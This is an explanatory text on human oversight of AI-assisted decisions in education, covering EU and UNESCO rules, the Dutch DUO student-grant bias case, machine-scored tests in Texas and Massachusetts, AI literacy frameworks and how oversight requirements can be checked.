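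Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets people obtain human intervention and contest a decision, but only if the decision was solely automated. The GDPR's separate right of access covers explanations. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check (case C-203/22). The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. A scholarship office could do this by telling an applicant how much higher her marks would have had to be.

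Article 86 of the AI Act also covers AI-assisted decisions. If a decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. People probably cannot rely on this right before December 2027.

The Council of Europe convention goes further by requiring states to ensure that people have enough information to contest a decision that AI made or substantially informed and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. A rural applicant could argue that the university should not use the model at all, if her country has ratified the convention and passed a law allowing such a challenge.

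| Text | Decisions covered | Explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Recommendation, paragraph 38 | Any decision that AI made or informed | Information on request; reasons if rights and freedoms are affected | A designated staff member can review and correct it |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions based on a contract or consent | Under the separate right of access | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
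| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Decisions that AI made or substantially informed, where they affect human rights | Enough to contest the decision | A complaint to a competent authority |

Under the two EU laws, an applicant whom a machine refused by itself may be entitled to have a person look at her case, but one refused after 72 seconds by a reviewer with real influence is entitled only to an explanation. Many countries let people appeal against a public university's decisions under ordinary administrative law, which closes this gap for some applicants.

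### Audits, whistle-blowers and authorities

An applicant cannot tell from her own refusal whether the model refuses one group more often than another. In the earlier example, the model refused 98% of rural applicants and 88% of urban ones, so almost every applicant she knows was probably refused too, wherever they live. Someone has to compare the totals for both groups to find the difference.

Paragraph 43 of the Recommendation therefore calls for audits and for AI systems whose workings an auditor can trace. It also calls for protecting whistle-blowers, such as a clerk in the scholarship office who notices how few awards go to applicants from villages. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistle-blower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, and lets anyone complain to the authority that supervises AI products.

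Under paragraph 62 of UNESCO's Recommendation, states that acquire AI systems for uses sensitive to human rights should have suitable authorities, including independent data protection authorities, monitor the systems' effects. Its examples are policing, welfare, employment, the media, health care and the courts. The list omits education, but "such as" shows that it is open. A ministry that wanted to avoid monitoring could point to the omission, but it would have trouble explaining why a grant for a student's living costs differs from welfare.

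In September 2026, education ministers took up several of these demands in a Ministerial Statement on safeguarding education as a common good in the age of AI, which they adopted in Paris during UNESCO's Digital Learning Week. *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》* (穆, 2026), a China Education Daily report based on UNESCO's website, gives the number of countries as 23. Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026) gives it as 25, including Brazil, the United Kingdom and Egypt. Either figure is only about one in eight of UNESCO's member states. The statement is a political commitment, like the Beijing Consensus of 2019.

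The ministers set eight priorities. According to 穆, the first is to set public-interest conditions for AI in education, including auditable systems and portable data. The last is to build the ministries' own capacity to evaluate, monitor and, if necessary, stop using AI systems. ABC Color's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026) adds that the ministers want mechanisms for interrupting the use of tools that pupils work with. They also ask providers to disclose risks before schools adopt a product and to accept responsibility for bias.

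The ministers also promise to work out the full cost of a system before adopting it, including the cost of leaving it. This less prominent commitment may matter more in practice, because a ministry that has moved all its exam marking to one company's software cannot pause that software if it has no other way to mark the next exams.

ABC Color quotes the ministers' statement as recognising that none of this is feasible where capacity is limited or does not exist. The ministers will consider sharing capacity within regions, which makes sense for small countries because one team could test the same grading tool for ten ministries. But even if a system is auditable, someone still has to pay for the audit, and none of the eight priorities gives students a way to get a wrong grade corrected.

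### The Dutch student grant checks

The Netherlands, one of the signatories, has already had to repair a large error of this kind. Its student finance agency, DUO, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents, and used to check whether they really did. Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), a letter from the education minister to parliament, describes how the checks worked:

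1. A computer gave each student risk points for age, type of education and distance from the parents' home, and sorted the students into six risk categories.
2. DUO's staff went through the list and chose whom to visit.
3. An outside firm visited the address or asked around the neighbourhood, and wrote a report.
4. DUO read the report and decided whether to reclaim the money, sometimes adding a fine.

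The scoring used so few factors that it might not count as AI under the AI Act. Otherwise the process resembled an AI-assisted decision, with people carrying out three of the four steps.

In June 2023 a joint investigation by the Higher Education Press Agency, Investico, NOS op 3 and the newspaper Trouw revealed that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*. The reporters had asked lawyers about the accused students they had defended, nearly all of whom had a migration background. The minister later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had to stop using the risk model at once.

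DUO's algorithm produced a biased result even though it did not contain ethnicity or nationality. DUO had cited that omission in its first defence, which the minister passed on in written answers to the Tweede Kamer. Algorithm Audit, an organisation that examines such systems, found that the automated step classed students with a non-European migration background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. DUO's staff then made the bias worse by selecting them for a home visit six times as often as students of Dutch origin.

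In its letter, the ministry reports no sign that individual officials did this deliberately. Their instructions not to visit student housing may explain part of it. If students with a migration background were less likely to live there, this seemingly neutral rule would have concentrated the visits on them.

DUO could have discovered much of this itself. It checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, and a later analysis of those years showed that age and level of education predicted misuse too poorly to justify using them. Whistle-blower protection makes warnings safer to give but does not ensure that anyone acts on them, and the ministry and DUO had also failed to act adequately on earlier warnings.

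Students could appeal throughout, and their appeals led DUO to change its guidelines for home visits several times, after judges found that a particular visit had gone wrong. But no single file showed the bias in how students were selected for visits. An explanation of the fine would have described what the visitors found at the address, but the student needed to know why she had been selected rather than a classmate.

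By November 2024, about 10,000 students had received penalties under the old selection process. About 80 of them had cases pending and 23 had asked DUO to reopen a closed case, together about 1%. Others had appealed earlier and lost. In October 2024, a court in Overijssel annulled one penalty, ruling that the discriminatory selection made the evidence unlawful. Investigators had already published proof of discrimination that the student could hardly have produced alone.

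The minister then decided to reverse every penalty from 2012 to June 2023, without waiting for students to ask. The repayments would cost €47 million, and administering them would cost another €14 million. Erasmus Magazine's *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025) reports that the first few dozen students received a total of €200,000 in February 2025.

In April 2026, the minister accepted in *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026) that the state was also liable for the damage the penalties had caused. The roughly 10,000 penalised students will be offered €2,000 plus interest, and can have their losses assessed individually instead. Another 12,000, whom inspectors visited but DUO did not penalise, will be offered €500. This second scheme should cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. Administration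 accounts for about €54 million of the €141 million total for both schemes.

Some of the money will go to students who did cheat. The ministry accepts this because it has no lawful evidence to tell them apart from the others. DUO also tested the risk model on up to 4,000 students between 2009 and 2012, but it does not know exactly who they were, so they have to come forward themselves.

DUO is handling the claims, although students questioned whether it would be objective. The ministry says one organisation can deal with repayment and damages together, and the ministry will pay for independent legal help. This is a reasonable compromise for a fixed offer of €2,000. The arrangement is weaker when a student claims much more and DUO has to judge how much harm its own conduct did. The ministry expects to finish reversing the penalties in 2028, so a student penalised in 2012 could wait sixteen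 years.

The data protection authority, the kind of body paragraph 62 describes, acted late and was still investigating in November 2024, more than a year after the press reports. According to Computable, a Dutch trade publication, the authority found no objective justification for the criteria DUO had used in checking about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) calls for strict regulation of risk profiling. But the ban on discrimination already covered DUO's conduct, and for about a decade nobody with the power to enforce it checked the results.

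### Machine-marked tests in Texas and Massachusetts

Faults in test scoring can be easier to find, because a teacher can read the answer and compare it with the mark. Texas began using computers to mark most written answers in its state tests in the 2023–24 school year. The Dallas school district doubted some of the low marks and sent back about 4,600 tests from spring 2024 for rescoring, and roughly 2,000 received higher scores.

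A district sends back the tests it finds most suspicious, and human scorers had also marked some of the answers, so this result does not mean the software got more than two in five answers wrong. But the case shows that the ability to appeal depends on money and staff. Texas charged $50 for a rescore that did not raise the mark, so the other 2,600 tests would have cost about $130,000. A large district can take that risk and has staff who can search thousands of results for odd marks. A family with one child has neither advantage, and an equally harsh mark in a small district may stand.

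In Massachusetts in 2025, the Lowell teacher's discovery of wrong AI scores led to the rescoring of about 1,400 essays from 145 districts, out of roughly 750,000 essays in total. Most of the affected students had probably never suspected an error, and none of them had to appeal.

As a safeguard, the state already had people give a second reading to about a tenth of the essays the AI had scored. If that tenth was a random sample taken while the fault lasted, it should have included about 140 of the faulty scores. Yet it was a teacher who raised the alarm. The second readers may have noticed individual discrepancies that nobody tallied.

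### Whether a right to appeal is enough

A university might argue that it need not review every recommendation as long as applicants can appeal. This argument has merit because appeals direct human attention to the applicants who think something went wrong, and those applicants can supply facts that the model never had.

Appeals also take less time than checking every application. Suppose the scholarship model wrongly refuses 250 applicants, as before, and correctly refuses 8,750. If 55 of the wrongly refused applicants and 5% of the correctly refused ones appeal, the university has about 490 appeals. At half an hour each, they take about 245 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for a six-minute check of every application.

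The weakness is in who those 55 are. Suppose 150 of the undeserved refusals went to urban applicants and 100 to rural ones. Urban applicants appeal in 30% of cases, perhaps because their schools employ advisers, and rural applicants in 10%. If the university upholds 80% of these justified appeals, it corrects

0.8 × 45 = 36 urban refusals and 0.8 × 10 = 8 rural ones.

That leaves 206 of the 250 mistakes uncorrected. Rural applicants' share of these has risen from 40% to about 45%, so a fair and careful appeals office has made the model's results slightly more unequal. The university could reduce this effect by charging no fee for appeals and by sending each refused applicant the main reasons and a one-page form instead of a link to its regulations.

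The quality of the review also matters. The Greek teachers corrected only about half the error in a harsh mark. An appeals reviewer who sees both the model's score and a colleague's confirmation of it may be even more inclined to leave the result alone, and would do better to read the application before seeing either.

An audit does not depend on complaints, so it can cover people who have no idea that anything went wrong. But it usually cannot identify which individuals the system wronged. If an auditor shows that rural applicants should have won about 200 awards instead of 40, then about 160 of the 1,960 who were refused have a grievance, but nobody knows which ones. Correcting the model helps next year's applicants but not those 160 people.

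To find the applicants who lost because of the fault, someone would have to reread all 1,960 applications, which would take about 327 hours at ten minutes each. The university could instead compensate everyone in the group, as the Dutch government did, though much of the money would go to people who would have lost anyway. Either remedy requires a list of the people the faulty version scored, and money that the university has not already given to the 1,000 winners.

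Complaints and audits work better when the same office sees both. The Dutch journalists found the pattern by pooling the cases of students who had contested their penalties separately. DUO could have done the same with its own appeals years earlier. A university could count its appeals by region and, whenever one succeeds, search its logs for other applicants with the same problem. For example, if the woman who nursed her father wins her appeal because the form had no space for special circumstances, the same problem affected everyone else who filled in that form.

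## Teaching people to exercise oversight

A right to appeal helps people only if they know that a model was involved in a decision about them and whom to write to. Reviewers need the skill to spot a model's mistakes as well as permission to disagree with it. UNESCO therefore treats oversight partly as something people need to learn. Paragraph 44 of the Recommendation calls for public education about AI so that everyone can make informed decisions about using it, and paragraph 101 calls for states to provide AI literacy education at all levels. The two 2024 frameworks turn these recommendations into teaching goals.

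There is also a more practical reason to teach oversight. Shafika Isaacs, who heads UNESCO's work on technology and AI in education, told Arab News that students and teachers now use AI privately, without first asking whether there is a policy or whether they have permission. A fifteen-year-old who asks a chatbot for help at home needs to know how to check the answer, because nobody else is there to do it.

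### Human agency

Both frameworks start with human agency, which is roughly people's ability to make their own choices and act on them. The New Zealand National Commission for UNESCO's *UNESCO AI competency Framework for Students and Teachers* summarises the aim as getting students to "understand and assert their agency in relation to AI". For example, a student exercises agency when she decides to write an essay herself and use a chatbot only for the spelling, but voluntarily gives some of it up if she pastes in whatever the chatbot suggests.

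A person can have agency without having human control, which is power over a system. The applicant who nursed her dying father may understand exactly why the scholarship model assessed her wrongly and decide to challenge the refusal, but she cannot change the model. Teaching can strengthen her agency, but only the university or the provider can give her control.

Isaacs describes student agency as the ability to make decisions for oneself and to recognise when AI is harmful, unethical or inaccurate. Recognising inaccuracy is the hardest of these to teach as a general skill. A student who knows little chemistry will probably not notice a chatbot's chemistry errors, even if she has learned a lot about chatbots.

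### The structure of the two frameworks

The student framework has four aspects and three levels, which make twelve blocks.

| Level | Human-centred mindset | Ethics of AI | AI techniques and applications | AI system design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand | Human agency | Embodied ethics | AI foundations | Problem scoping |
| 2. Apply | Human accountability | Safe and responsible use | Application skills | Architecture design |
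| 3. Create | AI society citizenship | Ethics by design | Creating AI tools | Iteration and feedback loops |

Some blocks outside the human-centred column also concern oversight. "Embodied ethics" means working through dilemmas until ethical principles become a habit, and "problem scoping" includes judging when not to use AI.

The teacher framework has a fifth aspect, because it also covers teachers' own professional learning, and so has fifteen blocks.

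| Level | Human-centred mindset | Ethics of AI | AI foundations and applications | AI pedagogy | AI for professional development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acquire | Human agency | Ethical principles | Basic AI techniques and applications | AI-assisted teaching | AI enabling lifelong professional learning |
| 2. Deepen | Human accountability | Safe and responsible use | Application skills | AI-pedagogy integration | AI to enhance organizational learning |
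| 3. Create | Social responsibility | Co-creating ethical rules | Creating with AI | AI-enhanced pedagogical transformation | AI to support professional transformation |

According to Miao (2026), in *Human-centred AI competency development*, UNESCO expects all students to master the second level before they leave school. The third is for extended or elective courses. Among the levels for teachers, the first is for everyone, the second for "master teachers" and the third for "expert teachers".

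Human accountability is at the second level in both frameworks. Every school leaver is supposed to study it, but ordinary teachers are not, even though they grade essays with AI tools and have to answer for the grades. The frameworks are meant to be adapted, so a ministry could move the accountability block to the first level for teachers, and probably should.

### From agency to citizenship

The human-centred column of each table broadens from level to level. At the first level, students learn that people lead AI, that governments and institutions can control it, and that the balance between human and machine agency varies by task. Teachers learn how human decisions at each stage of the AI life cycle affect the result, and that relying too much on AI can weaken people's thinking.

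At the accountability level, students move from their own use of AI to its use in decisions about other people. They learn that AI creators and providers have legal obligations, and that anyone who uses AI to make decisions about people has legal and social responsibilities. Teachers look for specific tools and situations in which nobody is accountable, and study how accountability relates to their own rights.

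The strand ends with citizenship for students and social responsibility for teachers. Students consider what they owe to a society that uses AI, and teachers consider how to protect people's well-being from commercially driven manipulation. The student goals also include a sense of "self-actualization as an AI citizen", which is too vague for a teacher to plan a lesson around.

Isaacs told Arab News that the current version of the competency framework does not do enough to cultivate human connection, including between learners and teachers. Such connection also matters for oversight, because a student who suspects that software has misjudged her essay is more likely to mention it to a teacher she already talks to.

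### Three classroom activities

Miao lists "unplugged" settings (those without computers) among the suitable places to teach human agency. Three of UNESCO's proposed activities work well with pen and paper. The cases and timings below are invented, and a teacher could replace them with local ones.

The simplest activity is to map human agency across a tool's life cycle. The class picks a tool that the school uses, such as software that comments on essays, and draws a column on the wall for each stage from data to monitoring. In groups, students write a card for every choice they can think of, noting who made it, what else that person could have chosen and who could reverse it now. They spend about twenty minutes searching the provider's website for answers, then mark in red every card they could not complete. Most of the red cards will probably be in the data and training columns. The class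 then writes to the provider with its three most important questions. The students would learn something about the tool from either a useful reply or no reply.

The mock AI Act courtroom needs a double lesson. In an example case, a company sells camera software that labels students "attentive" or "bored" from their faces, and a teacher lowers a student's participation mark after seeing the "bored" label eleven times. One group plays the authority that enforces the Act, others play the company and the school, and three students act as judges. Each side gets a page of facts and the relevant extracts from the Act, prepares for twenty minutes and speaks for five. The judges ask questions and then give written reasons for their ruling.

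The company will probably argue that a teacher made the final decision. The judges should reject this argument, because the Act's ban on inferring emotions in schools applies even if a person reviews the output. The teacher can then change the case so that the software guesses students' moods from the words in their essays instead of their faces. The ban would then not apply, because it covers only systems that use biometric data, such as facial features or voices. Students can discuss whether that difference makes sense.

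The courtroom exercise is slightly misleading about the law, since the student who lost marks could not use the Act to claim compensation. Students outside the EU would also learn more from a hearing under their own country's laws, even if the judges find that no law applies.

The loan activity asks students to trace who decided what, and then to seek redress. They receive a letter refusing a woman a loan, and five cards with the facts:

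- the bank's managers set the minimum credit score at 600;
- a credit agency calculated her score as 540;
- the agency's formula deducts 25 points for each change of address in the past year;
- the agency's records show three changes, but she has not moved;
- a bank employee confirmed the refusal after 20 seconds.

Students draw the chain of decisions and note beside each person what they knew and could have changed. They should find that only the agency can correct the record and only the bank can grant the loan. With the correct address history, the applicant's score would be 540 + 75 = 615, which is enough. The students then write to the agency to request a copy of her data and a correction, and to the bank to request its reasons and a new decision by a person. Classmates playing the agency and the bank may use only the powers on their cards to respond. If both refuse, the students draft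 a complaint to the data protection authority.

This last activity is the most useful of the three because students practise something they may have to do as adults. But the cards give them facts that a real applicant would have to work hard to get, so a teacher could repeat the activity with two of those facts missing.

### How schools are to assess the learning

UNESCO wants assessment to be based on performance in a realistic context. Miao's template for teachers has goals for each block, adapted to the teacher's background, and assessment items based on examples, but the grading criteria for every block are still "To be defined". Miao also says that China still has to professionalise the evaluation of AI competency. A ministry that adopts the frameworks therefore has a description of what people should learn, but no standard for deciding whether they have learned it.

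An examiner could test students' ability to question AI outputs by giving them ten AI answers on a topic they have studied, four of them wrong, and asking which they would accept. A student who rejects all ten catches every error but makes only four correct decisions. A student who catches three errors and wrongly rejects one good answer makes eight. If the exam counted only the errors caught, the first student would score higher, and schools would end up teaching students to distrust every AI answer.

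The frameworks combine values with knowledge and skills, but values are harder to test. A student who writes in an exam that humans must stay accountable may only be writing what the teacher wants to read. The letters from the loan activity would be better evidence, because they show whether the student can find the responsible organisation and ask it for the right thing.

### Adoption by 2026

By UNESCO's count, about 15 countries had or were developing AI curricula for schools in 2022, and seven had AI frameworks or training programmes for teachers. By September 2026, UNESCO had worked with more than 60 member states to adapt the frameworks. Miao reports that over 50 countries are developing or completing national AI competency frameworks, and that UNESCO's seminars have trained more than 1,500 policy-makers from around 130 countries.

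These figures measure activity more than teaching. Isaacs said that UNESCO had "engaged" the 60-plus states, and she used the same word for its talks with Saudi Arabia's education ministry, which has not formally endorsed the frameworks. She said that communities working specifically on the student competencies had reached about 11,000 students. National curricula may reach far more, but the number of countries doesn't show how much of the human-centred strand those curricula include.

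Beijing's 2025 guidelines show how much a local curriculum can differ. The city's plan for grades 1 to 12 has four modules. Three cover what AI is, how to use it and how it works, and the fourth covers ethics and society, under headings such as "AI and humanity". No heading in the outline refers to accountability, oversight or redress, although the lessons on ethics and society may well deal with accountability.

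### The European and OECD alternatives

The European Commission and the OECD published a draft AI literacy framework for schools, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, in May 2025. It has 22 competences in four domains: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. One competence is evaluating whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output, which is close to a reviewer's job. Others concern whether to use AI for a task and how to give it instructions.

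The draft focuses more than UNESCO's framework on how students use AI tools, and less on who is responsible for decisions about people. A student could learn to use a chatbot carefully without learning how to challenge a loan refusal. But narrower skills are easier to test. The OECD plans to assess media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA, its international test of fifteen-year-olds, which should give governments comparable figures on what students can do. There is no similar test for UNESCO's twelve blocks.

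Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI literacy at work in the EU. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the employers' duty with a call for member states and the Commission itself to encourage AI literacy. The legislators instead kept a duty on providers and deployers but weakened it, requiring only that they take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. A university could comply by offering a sensible course, even if its scholarship reviewers learned little from it.

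From December 2027, those reviewers will in any case come under the stricter requirement that deployers of high-risk systems assign oversight to competent, trained people. Neither rule covers applicants, because although the Act's definition of AI literacy mentions people affected by AI systems, Article 4 applies only to staff and others who operate systems for the organisation.

### Whether such teaching works

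There is little evidence that AI literacy teaching makes people better at questioning AI outputs, and no published trial of either UNESCO framework appears to have measured this. Miao reports that policy-makers and curriculum developers validated the frameworks' aspects, but ministries can conclude from this only that experts find the categories reasonable.

Part of the problem is measurement. Tomáš Lintner's *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (2024) found 16 scales, of which 13 ask people to rate their own AI literacy and only three test what they can do. People who rate themselves more highly after a course may have learned something, or they may just have become more confident.

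In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had people solve logic problems with ChatGPT. The participants overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This correlation doesn't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident, but it is a reason not to assume that people who know more about AI will check it more carefully. Isaacs says UNESCO is bringing back metacognition, the ability to reflect on and monitor one's own thinking, which these participants lacked.

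The most direct test is a randomised experiment with high school students, reported in Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru's *Short-term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations* (2025). Some students first read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it led students to ignore more of the correct suggestions. If scholarship reviewers reacted in the same way, the training would lead them to reject more of the model's correct recommendations without catching more of its mistakes.

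One short text is a weak version of the teaching UNESCO has in mind, and a year of practice might work much better. But planted errors misled the Pakistani doctors even though they had taken a 20-hour course, so more hours of general teaching may not be enough either.

More specific training has done somewhat better. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin (2022) randomly assigned people to different tutorials before they made decisions with a model's help. An interactive tutorial about the particular model reduced over-reliance on unfamiliar kinds of cases, but only among people who were already good at the task. This supports the suspicion that knowing the subject is at least as important as knowing about AI. For example, a chemistry teacher may do more than an AI literacy teacher to help students catch a chatbot's chemical errors.

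Schools can also teach students a routine for checking information. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), by Sam Wineburg and colleagues, describes six 50-minute lessons in which American high school students learned to look up what other sources report about a website before trusting it. In a study of 499 students, those who had the lessons became better at judging websites than those who had ordinary classes. The same habit should work for a chatbot's factual claims, but it would not help with an AI's scholarship recommendation, because no other source lists who deserves an award.

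### Who carries the burden

Critics can object that AI literacy makes the least powerful people do the work of firms and states. If a grading tool is unreliable, the provider could fix it or the ministry could refuse to buy it, but under a literacy programme thousands of teachers have to watch for its errors instead. This is also inefficient. If 10,000 teachers each spend two hours testing the same tool, they spend 20,000 hours, and none of them sees enough essays to find a fault that affects one in twenty. A ministry team could run a much better test in a few hundred hours. And once every teacher has had the training, a provider can blame a wrong grade on the teacher for not catching it.

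The teacher framework says that regulators and providers must act first. Miao's first implementation strategy is to regulate AI and ensure trustworthy tools for education, with checks that include security, bias, accuracy, suitability for different ages and the provider's business model. Teachers need competence to use AI well, but competence alone is not enough, and Miao writes that teachers should not be held accountable for creating conditions "beyond their duties". Policymakers should also weigh AI against other priorities before promoting it to teachers who are already overloaded.

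This answers the objection in principle, but not entirely in practice. The framework's readers are mostly people who train teachers, and they cannot make a regulator act. Some of the framework's own goals also weaken this answer, because the first level, which is meant for all teachers, includes testing AI tools as a user and validating them for teaching. A ministry that wanted to save money could cite those goals to justify skipping its own tests.

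The order is also hard to follow when people already use AI without permission. Isaacs criticises ministries that buy devices before training teachers and students, and she is right about purchases that a ministry controls. But a ministry cannot make students wait until the regulator is ready before they use chatbots privately, so the teaching for that use has to start now.

Isaacs adds that law depends on the active participation and awareness of students and teachers. This is true of enforcing laws, though often not of passing them. The wrong essay scores in Massachusetts came to light partly because a teacher reported a problem, and the biased Dutch grant checks partly because students contested their penalties. It is therefore reasonable to ask people to learn AI literacy when someone with more power will act on what they report. A school that trains its students to question an AI-suggested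 grade should also tell them who will review the grade and by when.

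## Turning the principles into requirements that can be checked

A principle becomes operational, meaning that people can act on it and others can test it, once it has a named person or organization responsible for it, a stated requirement, evidence that the requirement was met, and a consequence if it was not. For example, a parent can check whether a school kept its promise to review a disputed grade within ten days, but has nothing so specific to check if the school promises only that "humans remain in control".

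The table rewrites "humans remain in control" in that form for the scholarship office. The numbers are invented.

| Duty-holder | Requirement | Evidence | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Let authorised staff change any recommendation and halt the whole batch | A trial on last year's applications, which an inspector can repeat | The university rejects the software and withholds payment |
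| The head of scholarships | Give reviewers the full application and at least six minutes for each one | Staff rotas, screenshots and time-stamped logs | Letters from any overloaded day wait for a second review |
| The head of scholarships | Show that reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors and change at most 2% of correct recommendations | A test before each round of awards | Staff read every application without the model |
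| The governing board | Have an outside panel reread 300 refusals a year, half of them rural | A published report | The ministry forbids the model for the next round |

Anyone can dispute the 80% figure, which is an advantage over the original slogan. If the model makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases, reviewers who barely pass the test would miss 100 of them and introduce 190 new ones, leaving 290. Someone might therefore reasonably want a stricter limit on changes to correct decisions.

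The head of scholarships is responsible for passing the test because reviewers do not set their own hours. A university that had set aside 200 hours for checking that takes 1,000 would have to change its plan before signing this table. The third consequence is also expensive, and a university with no readers in reserve would be tempted to ignore a failed test. Only the last row gives an outsider the power to act.

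### UNESCO's assessment tools

In paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, UNESCO committed to developing a method for judging how ready a country is to carry out the text, and to supporting a method for assessing individual systems. Paragraphs 50 to 53 ask states to introduce impact assessments, monitor systems throughout the life cycle and give public authorities a procedure that includes external review.

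UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a long questionnaire, mainly for officials who buy AI systems. They begin it before the purchase, can send parts of it to bidders, and return to it regularly once the system is in use. UNESCO asks whether the system has the authority to make decisions that affect people and, if so, whether each decision gets "meaningful human oversight before it takes effect". It also asks who can override the system, what biases they might introduce, and whether anyone monitors them. Monitoring is worth asking about because a biased reviewer can override a fair decision.

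Officials must also describe the extreme cases in which they would stop the system immediately. This is the closest the questionnaire comes to setting a consequence. If they write those cases down before anything goes wrong, an inspector can later compare them with what happened.

The assessment has no pass mark, apart from an initial screening that rules out social scoring and mass surveillance. An official could buy a system after writing that nobody can override it. A supplier that wants the contract may fill in much of the form, and UNESCO only encourages governments to publish it. The answers become more useful if the buyer copies them into the contract, as UNESCO suggests, because a false answer is then a breach.

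UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) covers whole countries. An independent consultant or research organisation finds out, for example, whether the government tells people when AI systems make decisions about them in public services, whether the law provides redress for harm, and whether anyone has assessed how well that law works. Most of these answers are easy to verify, but they contain little information about what happens in a particular office.

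*The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* describes an assessment by TNO Vector, a Dutch research group, for the ministries of education and the interior. The education ministry is also responsible for DUO, the student finance agency whose biased checks went uncorrected for about a decade. UNESCO did not design the method to find such an agency, so a good national result is no evidence that there isn't one. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* has the same limitation, as it turns the Recommendation's principle of human oversight and determination into an indicator for countries.

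### The European and international standards

Standards should be more specific. Under the AI Act, once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised European standard, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. The people who write the standard on human oversight will therefore largely decide what "effective" oversight means in practice.

That standard is still a draft. In December 2025, Spain's agency for supervising AI still listed human oversight as part of a draft that also covered logging and transparency (AESIA, 2025). Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the English version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. A copy costs at least €105.20, which will discourage applicants who want to know how much oversight they can expect.

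The draft has clauses on reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, monitoring continuously, dealing with overloaded reviewers and overriding outputs. It has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. The testing clause could matter most, because Article 14 of the Act mentions only awareness, and a test produces a result that an inspector can read. AESIA's non-binding guide already recommends something similar, a "forced error" mode that the provider would build into the system to find out whether the people using it trust its output too much.

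DIN says the draft is mainly for organisations, in any sector, that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it is unlikely to specify how many minutes a scholarship office needs to review an application. The international counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment as a draft until 16 February 2026. Guidance consists of recommendations, so a vendor's claim to follow it would be hard to disprove.

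In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that organisations can always justify their choices afterwards. They compare two ways of testing compliance, checklists and experiments. Checklists are cheap, but an organisation may pass one even if its oversight does not work. Experiments show whether reviewers catch errors, but they need expertise and money, and the results may not hold in another workplace or after a software update.

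Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. Waiting for an unclear result is too lenient for high-stakes decisions, because a checklist can give a clear result about an office whose reviewers catch no errors. A small college could not design its own experiment, but a ministry could write one set of test cases for all the country's colleges to use.

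### Guiding questions for recruitment systems

The most detailed checklist is a recruitment toolkit by Punzi and colleagues, which breaks the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems into 94 items and 488 guiding questions. If each question took 15 minutes, a provider would need about 122 hours to answer them all. The provider has to satisfy every item and supply evidence. For example, to justify using candidates' work history, it might remove that history from a set of CVs and report how the scores change.

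The questions differ a great deal in how much an answer proves.

| Question, in shortened form | Source | What an inspector could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does an audit trail record all the system's decisions? | UNESCO | Pick an application and look for it in the log |
| How quickly can managers revoke someone's power to override? | UNESCO | Ask them to do it and time them |
| Does each decision get meaningful human oversight? | UNESCO | Very little, until someone defines "meaningful" |
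| How does the system log overrides? | Punzi and colleagues | Make an override and look for the entry |
| How long did the deployer take to suspend the system after the first sign of risk? | Punzi and colleagues | Compare two times in the log |
| Do reviewers know the risks of automation bias? | Punzi and colleagues | Check that they attended the training, which does not show they learned anything |

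Even the verifiable items mostly concern whether people could exercise oversight. For example, a complete log of overrides does not show that reviewers changed the right recommendations. Punzi and colleagues leave empirical testing of the toolkit to future work, so nobody yet knows whether providers who answer all 488 questions build better systems.

### What an inspector could measure

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is the easiest number to collect, but it doesn't show how many errors they miss. Suppose reviewers change 100 of 10,000 recommendations, a rate of 1%. They may have caught all 100 of the model's errors, or they may have caught 100 of 1,000 and let 900 wrong decisions through. Setting a minimum rate would be a mistake, because in the first case reviewers could reach a 5% minimum only by overturning 400 correct recommendations.

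The rate at which reviewers change recommendations is more informative when compared across reviewers or over time. If the office assigns files at random and one reviewer changes 0.2% of recommendations while colleagues change 4%, a manager should find out why. A manager should also investigate a sudden fall in the rate after a software update, although the new version may just be better.

Time per case can prove that a review was bad but not that it was good. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on an application that takes ten minutes to read has not read all of it. But an average of six minutes could come from a reviewer who spends eleven and a half minutes on half the files and 30 seconds on the rest, or who leaves a file open while doing something else. An inspector should therefore check the shortest times as well as the average, and check both separately for refusals.

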